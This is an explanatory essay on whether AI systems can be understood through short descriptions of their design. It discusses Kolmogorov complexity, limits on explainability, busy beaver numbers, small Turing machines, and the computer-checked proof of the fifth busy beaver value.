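# Can complex AI systems be understood through compact descriptions of their design?

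## What is a compact description of an AI system, and what would it let us understand?

A compact description of an AI system is an account much shorter than the system itself. The core of a program that produces a language model fits on a few pages, but the finished model consists of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can briefly explain how they work together. Researchers disagree about how much those few pages explain and whether a short account of the finished model exists. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a description, how to measure its length, and what someone could do with one.

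### Neural networks, weights and training

The models behind chatbots and image generators are neural networks. A neural network is a long arithmetic formula arranged in layers of small units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the answer on. The network takes in a picture or text as a list of numbers and outputs other numbers, which might represent the probability of each possible next word.

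Engineers choose an architecture (the plan of layers and connections), an objective (a score for how good the outputs are) and a learning rule (a procedure for changing the weights to improve the score), and they supply data. Training then sets the weights, which nobody picks by hand. For a language model, the usual objective is to give high probability to the word that came next in a text. Training runs the network on some examples, calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would improve the score, adjusts all the weights accordingly and repeats the process with the next examples. Developers call this stage pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, it uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training,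 developers train the model further on narrower data or reward it for the outputs they want.

In an image network, early layers may learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers may combine these into faces. No engineer wrote these detectors. Most leading models share one architecture, the transformer, so a specialist can name the design of such a model in one word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists poor understanding of models' inner workings among the technical obstacles to managing their risks.

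### Design, trained model, behaviour

One way to describe an AI system is by its design, meaning the architecture, objective, learning rule and data source that its makers start from. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has written a Python script of about 200 lines, microgpt, that trains and runs a small language model without any outside library. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), a blog post about the script, quotes its opening comment: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." This claim holds up well for the bare design but less well for commercial products, whose makers also filter data, collect human feedback and join several models together.

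Another choice is the trained model, which is the network with the weights that training produced. Nicholas Carlini wrote a C program that runs GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. His figures for the program add up to about 3,100 bytes, including 600 for the transformer and 300 for the neural-network layers. About 300 more bytes load the weights from a file, which contains nearly all of the trained model. At 16 bits per weight, a network with a billion weights takes 16 billion bits to write down, and shortening the C code doesn't reduce that number.

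A system's behaviour is the output it gives for every possible input. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines an AI system as a function from inputs to outputs and leaves out the implementation. Different trained models can have the same behaviour. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. One design can also produce different trained models, because the weights depend on the random numbers that training starts from.

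A design may look shorter than it is because it only names its data source. "Train on text from the web" is six words, but it refers to more text than anyone could recite. How compact the description is depends largely on whether one chooses to count that text as part of it.

### How long is a description?

Description length is the number of bits that it takes to specify an object in a fixed language. To define the shortest possible description, mathematicians use a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite table of rules that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine U can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x and halt, or as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write it,

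K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits, and p has to encode its own length so that U can tell where it ends. There is also a conditional version, K(x | y), for the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y as input. The choice about data is then a choice between K(weights | data) and K(weights).

Neither a million decimal digits of pi nor a record of a million coin tosses shows an obvious pattern. Written out, the digits of pi take about 3.3 million bits. But mathematicians know simple formulas for pi, and a program that uses one to compute a million digits can fit into a couple of hundred characters, or under 2,000 bits. A billion digits would take three more characters, for the extra zeros.

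The coin tosses take a million bits to describe, and a much shorter description almost certainly doesn't exist. There are 2ⁿ possible records of n tosses, but at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ self-delimiting programs of n − c bits or fewer, each of which outputs at most one record. So the chance that a record of fair tosses has a program at least c bits shorter than the record is at most 2⁻ᶜ. For c = 20, that is less than one in a million.

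Someone who did not recognise pi could easily take the two strings for the same kind of thing, and no general method would correct the mistake. K is not computable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary string and return its complexity. Failing to find a short program for a string is therefore little evidence that none exists, whether the string is a sequence of digits or the weights of a trained network.

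A string's complexity, the length of its shortest program, also depends on the programming language, but only to a limited extent. If a string has a short program in Python, someone using C can write a Python interpreter in C and append the Python program to it. The interpreter adds the same number of bits for every string. A string's complexities in any two universal languages therefore differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

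Rao calls the effect negligible for sufficiently complex functions, but how complex is sufficient depends on the length of the interpreter. Suppose the interpreter takes ten million bits. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of the length of 16 billion bits of weights. A 200-line script, however, at thirty characters a line, takes about 48,000 bits, so the interpreter is about two hundred times as long as the script. One could even invent a language in which a single symbol means "train a language model". The constant therefore has little effect on whether a large trained model has a short description, but it can outweigh any difference in length between two short designs.

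The line count of an AI program leaves out the other software it depends on. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes another Karpathy project, a full ChatGPT-style system with training code and a web interface in around 8,000 lines. Most of those lines are Python that calls PyTorch, a large library of ready-made neural network routines that isn't included in the count. Microgpt doesn't use such a library, but it still needs Python. Carlini wrote his own matrix routines in about 1,000 bytes, though his program can't run without a C compiler to build it.

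The guarantee that description lengths differ by at most a constant covers only universal languages. *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* gives the example of a program that takes a number below 10¹⁰⁰ and returns the next number up. This takes about one line in a general-purpose language, but in a language that allows only lookup tables, with every input listed beside its output, the program would not fit in the observable universe. People often try to explain networks in restricted languages, such as short lists of if-then rules. A behaviour with no short description in such a language may still have one as a program.

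### Exact and approximate descriptions

The descriptions so far have been exact, but people who ask for an explanation of an AI system usually want something they can hold in their heads, and will accept some error to get it. Rao treats the system as a function f and the explanation as a function g that stands in for it. If g agrees with f on every input, they are the same function, so no program for g can be shorter than K(f), the length of the shortest program for f. Any simpler function must differ from f on some inputs. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) treats an explanation as a string of characters and proves that a fixed procedure can turn a completely faithful one into a program for the function it explains. Such an explanation can therefore be shorter than the shortest program by at most a constant.

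Short exact explanations may still be possible under these theorems. The theorems show that an exact explanation must be at least K(f) long, but they don't show how large K(f) is. For example, a network with a billion weights that only added two numbers would have a one-line exact explanation.

If an explanation is allowed some error, the kind of error matters. Rao distinguishes the expected error, averaged over the inputs seen in practice, from the worst-case error over all inputs. An explanation that fails on one input in a million has a tiny expected error but may still be as wrong as possible on that input. That might be acceptable for forecasting sales, but not for certifying an aircraft controller. Rao also shows that an explanation of a limited region of inputs can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole function and still be accurate within that region, so one decision may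 be easy to explain even when the whole system is not.

### Four things "understanding" may mean

Suppose that someone does have a description in hand. "Understanding the system" could then mean any of these:

- being able to build a working system of the same sort;
- being able to predict what the system will do on a new input;
- being able to explain a particular output, by tracing what inside the system led to that answer and not another;
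- being able to change the system on purpose, altering one part of its behaviour and leaving the rest alone.

A description that lets us build an AI system or predict its outputs may not let us explain it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define an image recogniser whose millions of weights nobody can interpret. The full list of weights lets anyone with a computer predict an output by running the network, but it doesn't explain that output. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the dynamics of every neuron, the learning rule and the whole history of training examples. Even this knowledge doesn't settle what it would mean to understand such a network, a question the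 paper raises. Developers routinely change a model's behaviour through post-training without being able to explain its inner workings, but it is then hard for them to know what else they have changed.

A short description is not enough for any of the four. *Explanation* (2023) proposes that an explanation is an algorithm and an input that are together shorter than the statement they explain, and that the explanation is deeper when the program is shorter and runs faster. A large program that runs for a long time explains nothing, because nobody can trace it step by step. Kolmogorov complexity leaves out running time, so it is low even for the output of busy beaver machines, which are tiny programs that run for an enormous number of steps before halting.

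The game-playing program AlphaZero learned without any human games, from the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are simple to describe. A short program therefore produces the trained network, so by Kolmogorov's measure the network contains hardly any information. Finzi and colleagues think this measure is clearly inadequate here, because the network is large and plays better than any person. They propose measuring information relative to an observer with limited computing power.

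One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few fixed rules. An observer with unlimited computing power can simulate the grid, but a limited observer does better to learn which kinds of objects form and how they move. A description of these objects is longer than the rules but more useful to the limited observer for prediction.

### Succinct algorithms

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, proposes a definition of an algorithm meant to capture when a program has a short description worth having. In this definition, an algorithm is a finite graph whose points are stages of a computation and whose arrows are labeled with the names of operations on some kind of data. A program implements the algorithm if replacing each arrow with code for its operation can produce that program. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor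 of two numbers repeatedly takes remainders until it reaches zero. Many different programs implement this method because it doesn't specify how to compute a remainder, which can be done by repeated subtraction or in some other way.

By this definition a neural network threatens to count as an algorithm already: list its matrices, which are the tables of weights, and treat each multiplication as one step. Seiller objects that a list like that is not abstract enough to tell anyone anything, and adds a limit on size. Choose a function f that grows more slowly than its argument, in symbols f(n) = o(n), so that f(n)/n shrinks towards zero. A program P then has an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with

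size(A) ≤ f(size(P)).

If f is the square root, a program of size 16 billion needs an algorithm whose size is at most about 126,000. Seiller proposes that having such an algorithm is "a strong intensional form of explainability". "Intensional" means that it concerns how the program computes as well as which outputs it gives.

The counting argument from the coin tosses applies here too. The share of programs of size n that have an f-succinct algorithm tends to zero as n grows, and Seiller concludes that we should not expect a generic setting of a network's weights to have one. This is less reason for pessimism than it may seem, because training does not draw weights at random. Similarly, the first million digits of pi have a short program even though most strings of that length do not.

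The definition is also too permissive by itself, since a graph with a single arrow, labelled "run P", qualifies as an algorithm for P. The counting result also requires a fixed procedure that turns the algorithm back into the program, a condition Seiller mentions when making the link to Kolmogorov complexity. Because Seiller leaves the choice of f open, we cannot yet use the definition to judge any actual network.

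Building a model takes only its design, but a succinct algorithm for the trained model would help explain its outputs and perhaps help people change it on purpose. Whether a system has a compact description may well depend on whether we mean its design, the trained model or its behaviour, and each description may be useful for only some kinds of understanding.

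## How complicated can the behaviour of a very small machine be?

The table of rules for a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape is a complete description of its design, whereas a language model's training script leaves out the training data. We can also count how many bits the table takes. One machine whose table fits into six bytes runs for more than 47 million steps before it halts. Another has a table of about forty bytes, and deciding whether it ever halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

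### A three-state machine

A Turing machine works on an endless tape divided into squares, and in the machines discussed here each square holds a 0 or a 1. A head stands over one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of a few numbered states. Its finite controller is a table with one rule for each combination of state and symbol. At every step the machine follows the rule for its current state and the symbol under the head. The rule gives a symbol to write, a direction to move the head one square, and the next state. The size of a controller is its number of states, and with two symbols n states need 2n rules. The controller stays the same size however much tape the machine uses.

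Machlin and Stout (1990), in *The Complex Behavior of Simple Machines*, give an example with three states:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | write 1, move right, go to state 2 | write 1, move left, go to state 3 |
| 2 | write 1, move left, go to state 1 | write 1, move right, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | write 1, move left, go to state 2 | write 1, move right, halt |

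The machine starts in state 1 with a 0 in every square. The head never leaves a stretch of six squares, numbered 1 to 6 below, and it begins on square 4. Every rule writes a 1.

| Step | State | Square | Symbol read | Head moves to | Next state | Squares 1–6 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 000100 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 000110 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 000110 |
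| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 001110 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 011110 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 111110 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 111110 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 111110 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 111110 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 111110 |
| 11 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 111111 |
| 12 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 111111 |
| 13 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | halt | 111111 |

The machine halts after 13 steps and leaves six 1s, though neither number appears in its rules. The head builds a block of five 1s, crosses it in state 2, adds a sixth, and halts when it first reads a 1 in state 3. Small changes to the rules can greatly change this behaviour. If the rule for a 0 in state 2 kept the machine in state 2 instead of sending it to state 1, no rule would lead out of state 2, and the block of 1s would grow forever.

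### Busy beaver numbers

Some three-state machines take more than thirteen steps to halt. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a machine of a given size can run from a blank tape and still halt. For each n there are only finitely many n-state machines, so there is a largest number of steps, called the busy beaver number S(n), that any of them takes before halting.

In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson counts (4n + 1)²ⁿ possible tables with n states. Each of a table's 2n rules can halt the machine, or it can write one of two symbols, move in one of two directions and go to one of n states, which gives 4n + 1 options in total. With five states, each of the ten rules has 21 options, so there are 21¹⁰ tables, or about 16.7 trillion. This is less than 2⁴⁴, which is about 17.6 trillion, so 44 bits are enough to specify any one of them.

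| States | Possible tables | Bits to pick one | S(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 23 | 21 |
| 4 | about 7 billion | 33 | 107 |
| 5 | about 16.7 trillion | 44 | 47,176,870 |

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives a computer-assisted proof of the last entry. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the winning machine in 1989.

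For machines this small, the bit counts could easily depend mostly on the choice of language. But Aaronson points out that the definition of Turing machines is so old and so fixed that nobody can suspect researchers of adjusting the language to get impressive numbers.

The 47 million steps of the five-state winner have a much shorter description. Aaronson, drawing on an analysis by Pascal Michel, explains that the machine in effect keeps a number x on its tape, starting from 0, and repeats the following:

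- if x is divisible by 3, replace it with (5x + 18)/3;
- if x leaves remainder 1, replace it with (5x + 22)/3;
- if x leaves remainder 2, halt.

The values are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284, the last of which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. Each round takes roughly 5x²/9 steps, so the round that starts from 7,366 takes about 30 million. Anyone can check this sequence by hand in a few minutes, whereas a printout of the full run would be useless to most people. But an analyst had to find the sequence, because division by 3 does not appear in the table.

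Blanchard and colleagues estimate that about 80 per cent of the five-state machines on their list, which leaves out duplicates, just repeat one pattern of moves while drifting along the tape. But one machine that never halts runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop.

Six-state tables need only 56 bits, but ordinary notation is no longer enough for their running times. Mathematicians use up-arrows instead. One arrow means exponentiation, so 10↑3 is 1,000. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 10↑↑3 is 10 raised to the power of ten billion. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation:

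2↑↑↑5 = 2↑↑(2↑↑(2↑↑(2↑↑2))).

The innermost part, 2↑↑2, is 4, and 2↑↑4 is 65,536. The next stage, 2↑↑65,536, is a tower of powers made of 65,536 twos. The whole expression is a tower of twos whose height is the value of the previous tower.

In June 2025 a contributor who uses the name mxdys found a six-state machine that halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math*. The exact value of S(6) is still unknown. The online community that studies these machines keeps a history of the records on BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* page, starting with 436 steps in 1964. By 2010 the record had 36,535 digits, and in 2022 it was a power tower of about fifteen tens. The set of possible tables never changed, so all of this growth came from better searching and analysis.

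No program can compute an upper limit on S(n) for every n. If one could, we could find out whether any n-state machine halts by running it for that many steps. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question for all machines. Aaronson proves the stronger result that S(n) eventually exceeds every function a program can compute.

### Open problems in small tables

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, trying every pair of smaller primes, and halt if no pair adds up to the number. It halts if and only if the conjecture is false. A programmer who goes by "Code Golf Addict" proposed a machine like this with 27 states. Leng (2024) verified it with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and then noticed that 25 states were enough. The table for the 25-state machine takes about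 333 bits.

If we knew S(25), we could in theory settle the conjecture by running this machine for that many steps and checking whether it had halted, but S(25) is far too large for anyone to do this. Blanchard and colleagues point out that proving the value of S(25) would itself require settling whether this machine halts. Whether a certain 15-state machine halts depends in the same way on Paul Erdős's conjecture that every power of two above 2⁸ has at least one digit 2 in base three.

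Other machines are hard to predict because of limits on what can be proved. Most mathematics can be derived from a list of axioms called Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. In 2016 Stefan O'Rear built a 748-state machine that searches through all proofs from these axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent ZF cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the machine runs forever either. Nor can it prove the value of S(748), because such a proof could be extended to show that the machine runs forever, by running it for that many steps and checking that it had not halted.

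Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, asked whether the smallest n for which ZF cannot determine S(n) was closer to 10 or to 1,000,000. Their machine had 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the smaller machines that followed and links to machine-checked proofs for three of them, though the other entries may also be correct. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), also records some claims made on Twitter in September 2026.

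| States | Date | Builder | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson | relies on a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | no machine-checked proof listed |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | bachelor's thesis, no machine-checked proof listed |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | public code, no machine-checked proof listed |
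| 256 | September 2026 | "Mira", with GPT-6 Astra | claim on Twitter |
| 254 | October 2026 | "Mira", with ChatGPT | machine-checked |
| 230 | October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | machine-checked |
| 215 | October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | machine-checked |

The 215-state table takes about 4,200 bits, or 520 bytes, which is less than Carlini's C program uses for the transformer. Machines for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of primes, have shrunk too. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 744-state machine from 2016 and a 120-state machine from a September 2026 preprint. It also lists a 95-state machine from Google DeepMind that nobody outside the company has verified.

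Nobody knows the smallest number of states n for which ZF cannot prove the value of S(n). In 2020 Aaronson conjectured that ZF cannot prove the value of S(20). More recently, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he wondered whether seven, eight or nine states might be enough. These are guesses, although a six-state machine has already led researchers to an unsolved problem in number theory.

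Some of these machines behave in ways that are easy to describe. The Goldbach machine, for example, tests one even number after another, and that description covers most of what we would want to know about it. We can build the machine, explain any step it takes and predict which number it will test next, all without knowing whether it will ever halt.

### Guessing how many parts a machine has

Machlin and Stout studied machines with up to four states. After they removed duplicates, 603,712 four-state machines remained, and programs classified all but 210. They examined those by hand and found some that count in base 3 or base 4. A machine with only eight rules can also be a "tail-eating dragon", whose head sweeps back and forth, shortening a strip of symbols that it wrote earlier. When the strip is gone, the machine writes a longer one and starts again.

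Machlin and Stout conclude that people significantly overestimate how many states a machine needs to produce complicated behaviour. They argue that this gives a false impression of complexity and leads people to think that a system has many more components than it does.

Anyone can run the machine and check that eight rules are enough for a tail-eating dragon. The claim about people is a judgement, which Machlin and Stout base on their examples and on their opinion that most people would find it very hard to design machines like these. They did not show the behaviour to anyone and ask for a guess. The claim sounds plausible, but we don't know from this how large the error is or whether experts make it too.

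The Goldbach machines offer some indirect support. In 2016, Aaronson announced in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that Adam Yedidia had built one with 4,888 states, nearly 200 times as many as the current version needs. But Yedidia and Aaronson had written a programming language and compilers that produced Turing machines automatically, and compiled programs often contain far more than they need, so the 4,888 figure was not meant as an estimate of the minimum.

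That example also shows a weak point in the argument. Even if we knew the smallest number of states that could produce some behaviour, the machine we were studying might have many more. Someone who watched Yedidia's machine and guessed 25 states would have been badly wrong. With a neural network, we already know the number of weights, but we would like to know how few would have been enough.

The number of states is also a poor guide to the complexity of behaviour because simple behaviour can require many states. Machlin and Stout note that a machine that just moves right ten steps on a blank tape and halts needs at least ten states. It reads a 0 at every step, so if it ever returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same moves forever. It therefore needs at least twice as many states as the machine that runs for 47 million steps.

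### Universal machines and Rule 110

A much smaller table can search ZF for a contradiction if someone prepares the tape first. In 2009 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, and its table takes about 178 bits.

To use the machine, we would first have to translate our program into a bi-tag system, a primitive scheme that removes symbols from the front of a string and adds others to the end. We would then have to write that system's rules on the tape in the machine's code. For the search through ZF, the tape would have to start with a coded version of the axioms, the rules of proof and the search procedure. Aaronson objects to treating such machines as simple because they shift complexity into the format of their input. Busy beaver machines start from a blank tape, so their tables must contain everything the computation needs.

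Rule 110 is an even more extreme case. It works on an endless row of cells, each 0 or 1, which all change at the same moment. The new value of a cell depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours:

| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is the entire rule, and its eight bits are the number 110 written in binary. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that this rule is universal.

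A row of 0s stays a row of 0s under Rule 110, so the starting row has to supply the program. Cook's method translates a program into a cyclic tag system, which consists of a string of 0s and 1s and a list of words that it uses in rotation. At each step, the system deletes the first symbol of the string and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the current word to the end. Cook then represents the symbols and words as patterns that travel across a regular background and interact when they collide. The starting row must repeat the coded words forever on one side and timing signals forever on the other, with exact spacing so that the patterns collide as intended.

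Rule 110 could therefore run a language model, but the starting row would have to contain the description of that model. The program that translates a model's description into a starting row adds the same number of bits for every model, just as an interpreter does. The rule still matters, because Rule 0 turns every cell to 0, so no starting row could make it run a language model.

### Logical depth

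In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth that, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, takes running time into account. A simple version of the depth of a string x is

depth_s(x) = min{ T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s },

where T(p) is the number of steps that program p takes on the universal machine U. In words, it is the shortest time in which a program can produce x while being at most s bits longer than the shortest possible program. Bennett's final definition is slightly different and requires that nobody can compress the program itself by more than s bits. The allowance s is there because the very shortest program may be extremely slow when another program, only a few bits longer, is fast.

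Bennett wanted a measure of depth that would be high only for objects that have a short description and take a long time to compute from it. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program can print them quickly. A million coin tosses are almost certainly shallow too, because their shortest program only has to print a stored copy of the results.

A long run doesn't always produce a deep result. When the five-state winner halts, its tape holds 4,098 ones, and nearly all of the stretch the machine visited is the block 001 repeated. A short program could print that pattern without going through 47 million steps.

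A better candidate is the list of all 16.7 trillion five-state tables, each marked as halting or not. Now that we know S(5), a short program can produce this list by running every machine for up to 47,176,870 steps, which could take nearly 10²¹ steps in total. A slightly longer program that recognised common loops would be much faster, so the depth of the list depends on how many extra bits we allow for such shortcuts.

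Bennett also proved that a fast computation cannot turn a shallow string into a much deeper one, except by a very unlikely accident. The weights of a large language model may be deep relative to their training data, because a short script can produce them from the data, but only after weeks or months of computing. To prove that they are deep, someone would have to rule out every faster program of about the same length, and nobody knows how to do that.

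## Can a small machine's behaviour be worked out from its rules?

No single program can determine, for every possible machine, whether its rules will ever make it halt. But researchers have answered this question for every two-symbol machine with up to five states that starts on a blank tape. Several hundred six-state machines remain undecided, and for at least one of them, the answer depends on a number problem that nobody knows how to solve.

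### Why no program computes S(n)

A program that computed S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given machine eventually stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for all machines.

There is also a direct proof that no program can take any n and return a number at least as large as S(n). Suppose such a program exists, and that a Turing machine with 1,000 states runs it, counts down from the answer to zero and then halts. Add states that first write the input 1,100 on the tape. This number has eleven digits in binary, so about eleven extra states are enough. The finished machine has fewer than 1,100 states and it halts. But the countdown alone takes at least S(1,100) steps, and the earlier steps bring the total above that. No halting machine of that size can run for so long, so the program cannot exist. If the original machine needs more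 than 1,000 states, a larger input leads to the same contradiction, because the number of digits grows much more slowly than the number itself.

Machlin and Stout add that no program can give correct upper bounds for infinitely many machine sizes, even if it skips other sizes. A bound for machines with a million states also holds for machines with fewer, so infinitely many bounds would cover every size.

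For any particular n, some short program prints S(n), but we need a proof to know which number that is.

### Tree normal form

To prove the value of S(5), researchers had to deal with 16.7 trillion possible tables, many of which differ only in ways that don't affect the run. Allen Brady, who later proved the value of S(4), introduced a method called tree normal form, which fills in each rule only when the run reaches it.

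The method starts with an empty table. Suppose we choose a first rule that writes a 1, moves right and goes to state 2. The machine then reads a 0 in state 2 and needs another rule. There are 12 choices: two symbols, two directions, and three possible next states (1, 2, or a new one, which we can call 3). We try each choice as a separate branch of a tree, running the machine until it needs another rule and then branching again. A branch ends if the machine never needs another rule.

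If the first rule is instead to write a 0, move right and stay in state 1, the machine moves right forever and never uses the other nine rules. This one branch replaces 21⁹, or about 794 billion, complete five-state tables. The tree also leaves out mirror images and tables that differ only in how we number the states.

Blanchard and colleagues count 181,385,789 machines in the five-state tree, about one for every 92,000 tables. Nobody could have known the exact number in advance, because the tree branches only where a machine reaches a missing rule, and determining whether it ever does is the halting problem again.

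### Deciders

A decider is a program that examines a machine and returns "halts", "never halts" or "don't know". A correct decider never gives a wrong answer, but it must return "don't know" for some machines, since otherwise it would solve the halting problem.

The simplest deciders run the machine for a while and look for repetition. If the state, the head's position and the whole tape are ever the same as at an earlier step, the machine will go round the same loop forever. Other deciders work backwards from the halting step, a method called back-tracking. Machlin and Stout use this machine as an example:

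| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | write 1, move right, go to state 2 | write 1, move left, stay in state 1 |
| 2 | write 0, move left, go to state 1 | write 1, move left, go to state 3 |
| 3 | write 1, move right, go to state 4 | write 1, move left, stay in state 3 |
| 4 | no rule (halt) | write 0, move right, go to state 2 |

The proof that it never halts is short:

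1. The machine can halt only by reading a 0 in state 4.
2. The only way into state 4 is to read a 0 in state 3 and move right. To halt, the machine must therefore be in state 3 with a 0 on the next square to the right.
3. Both rules that lead to state 3 write a 1 and then move left. Whenever the machine is in state 3, the next square to the right therefore holds a 1.
4. The machine can therefore enter state 4 only on a 1, so it never halts.

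A reader could follow all four steps of this proof without learning whether the machine counts on its tape, sweeps back and forth across it or does something stranger.

Almost all the deciders in the five-state proof work forwards. They look for a set of configurations (each made up of a state, a head position and a tape) that includes the starting one, that no step leads out of, and in which the machine never halts. For the machine above, we can use the set of all configurations in which the square to the right of the head holds a 1 if the machine is in state 3, and the head is on a 1 if it is in state 4. This set includes countless tapes that the machine never produces, which makes it much easier to describe than the actual run. Blanchard and colleagues call this approach Closed Tape Language.

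### The four-state census

Machlin and Stout ran all 603,712 machines in their four-state tree for a couple of hundred steps. Of these, 182,604 halted, leaving 421,108. They then applied one test after another to the rest, and the table groups machines by the test that settled them.

| Result | Machines |
|---|---|
| Halted | 182,604 |
| Simple loop | 404,733 |
| Back-tracking proof | 10,363 |
| Christmas tree | 5,144 |
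| Shadow Christmas tree | 241 |
| Counter | 417 |
| Left for inspection by hand | 210 |

A simple loop either repeats a configuration exactly or repeats the same moves while drifting along the tape. In a machine called a Christmas tree, the head sweeps back and forth over a repeating pattern that grows with each sweep. The shadow version also leaves a growing strip at one edge that the head never crosses again. Other machines, called counters, count in binary.

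Simple loops make up about 96 per cent of the machines that never halt. Most of the research effort went into the rest, and the final step depended on human judgement. Brady's published proof of S(4) = 107 has the same weakness. He wrote that he had examined long printouts of the last machines and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. Machlin's separate work agreed with his result, but anyone checking either proof had to trust someone's reading of a couple of hundred machines.

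### The five-state proof

The early attempts on five states were even harder to check. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, who goes by Skelet, published a program that left 43 machines undecided, but it was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal. In 2008 Joachim Hertel claimed to have only 100 machines left after settling 900 by hand, but Blanchard and colleagues know of no public copy of his code or the proofs for those 900.

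In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online project in which volunteers, most of them without academic jobs, wrote deciders in whatever programming language they liked. Two years later, a contributor called mxdys, who later found the record six-state machine, released a complete proof in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof checker like Lean.

The Coq proof builds the whole tree, runs the deciders on every machine and proves that the deciders are correct. It takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only the 121 lines that contain the definitions and the statement of the theorem. The proof also confirms Brady's value for S(4).

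Improved versions of a technique from Skelet's program decided more than 99.87 per cent of the five-state machines that were not loops. None of the deciders could settle the last 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. Skelet had left all of them on his list or claimed to have solved them by hand. Skelet #10 runs two counters in a number system based on the Fibonacci numbers. Skelet #17 runs a disguised Gray code, a way of counting in which only one digit changes at a time. Its table fits into 44 bits, but the Coq proof that it never halts is almost 7,000 lines long, though a shorter proof may well exist.

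Skelet #1 behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps and then enters a loop. A computer running a billion billion steps per second would take more than 10²⁶ years to reach the loop, so researchers had to find rules for skipping long stretches of the run. Watching the machine for any practical length of time would have given the wrong impression of its eventual behaviour.

### Forecasts

Researchers have repeatedly predicted that the next busy beaver number would be out of reach.

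| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Radó, 1963: no known approach will give S(3), and S(4) is "entirely hopeless at present" | Shen Lin and Radó published S(3) about two years later, and Brady had S(4) by 1974 |
| Brady, 1990: nobody will ever prove that S(5) = 47,176,870 | mxdys released the Coq proof in 2024 |
| Machlin and Stout, 1990: S(5) might be possible with an enormous effort, but S(6) is hopeless | S(5) took a large group of volunteers two years, and S(6) is still open |
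| Blanchard and colleagues, 2025: nobody will ever prove S(6) | still open |

Machlin and Stout express their forecast by adapting a story Erdős told about a different problem. Aliens threaten to destroy the Earth unless we give them a value of S and prove it is correct. If they ask for S(5), we should put every mathematician and computer to work, but if they ask for S(6), we should attack the aliens.

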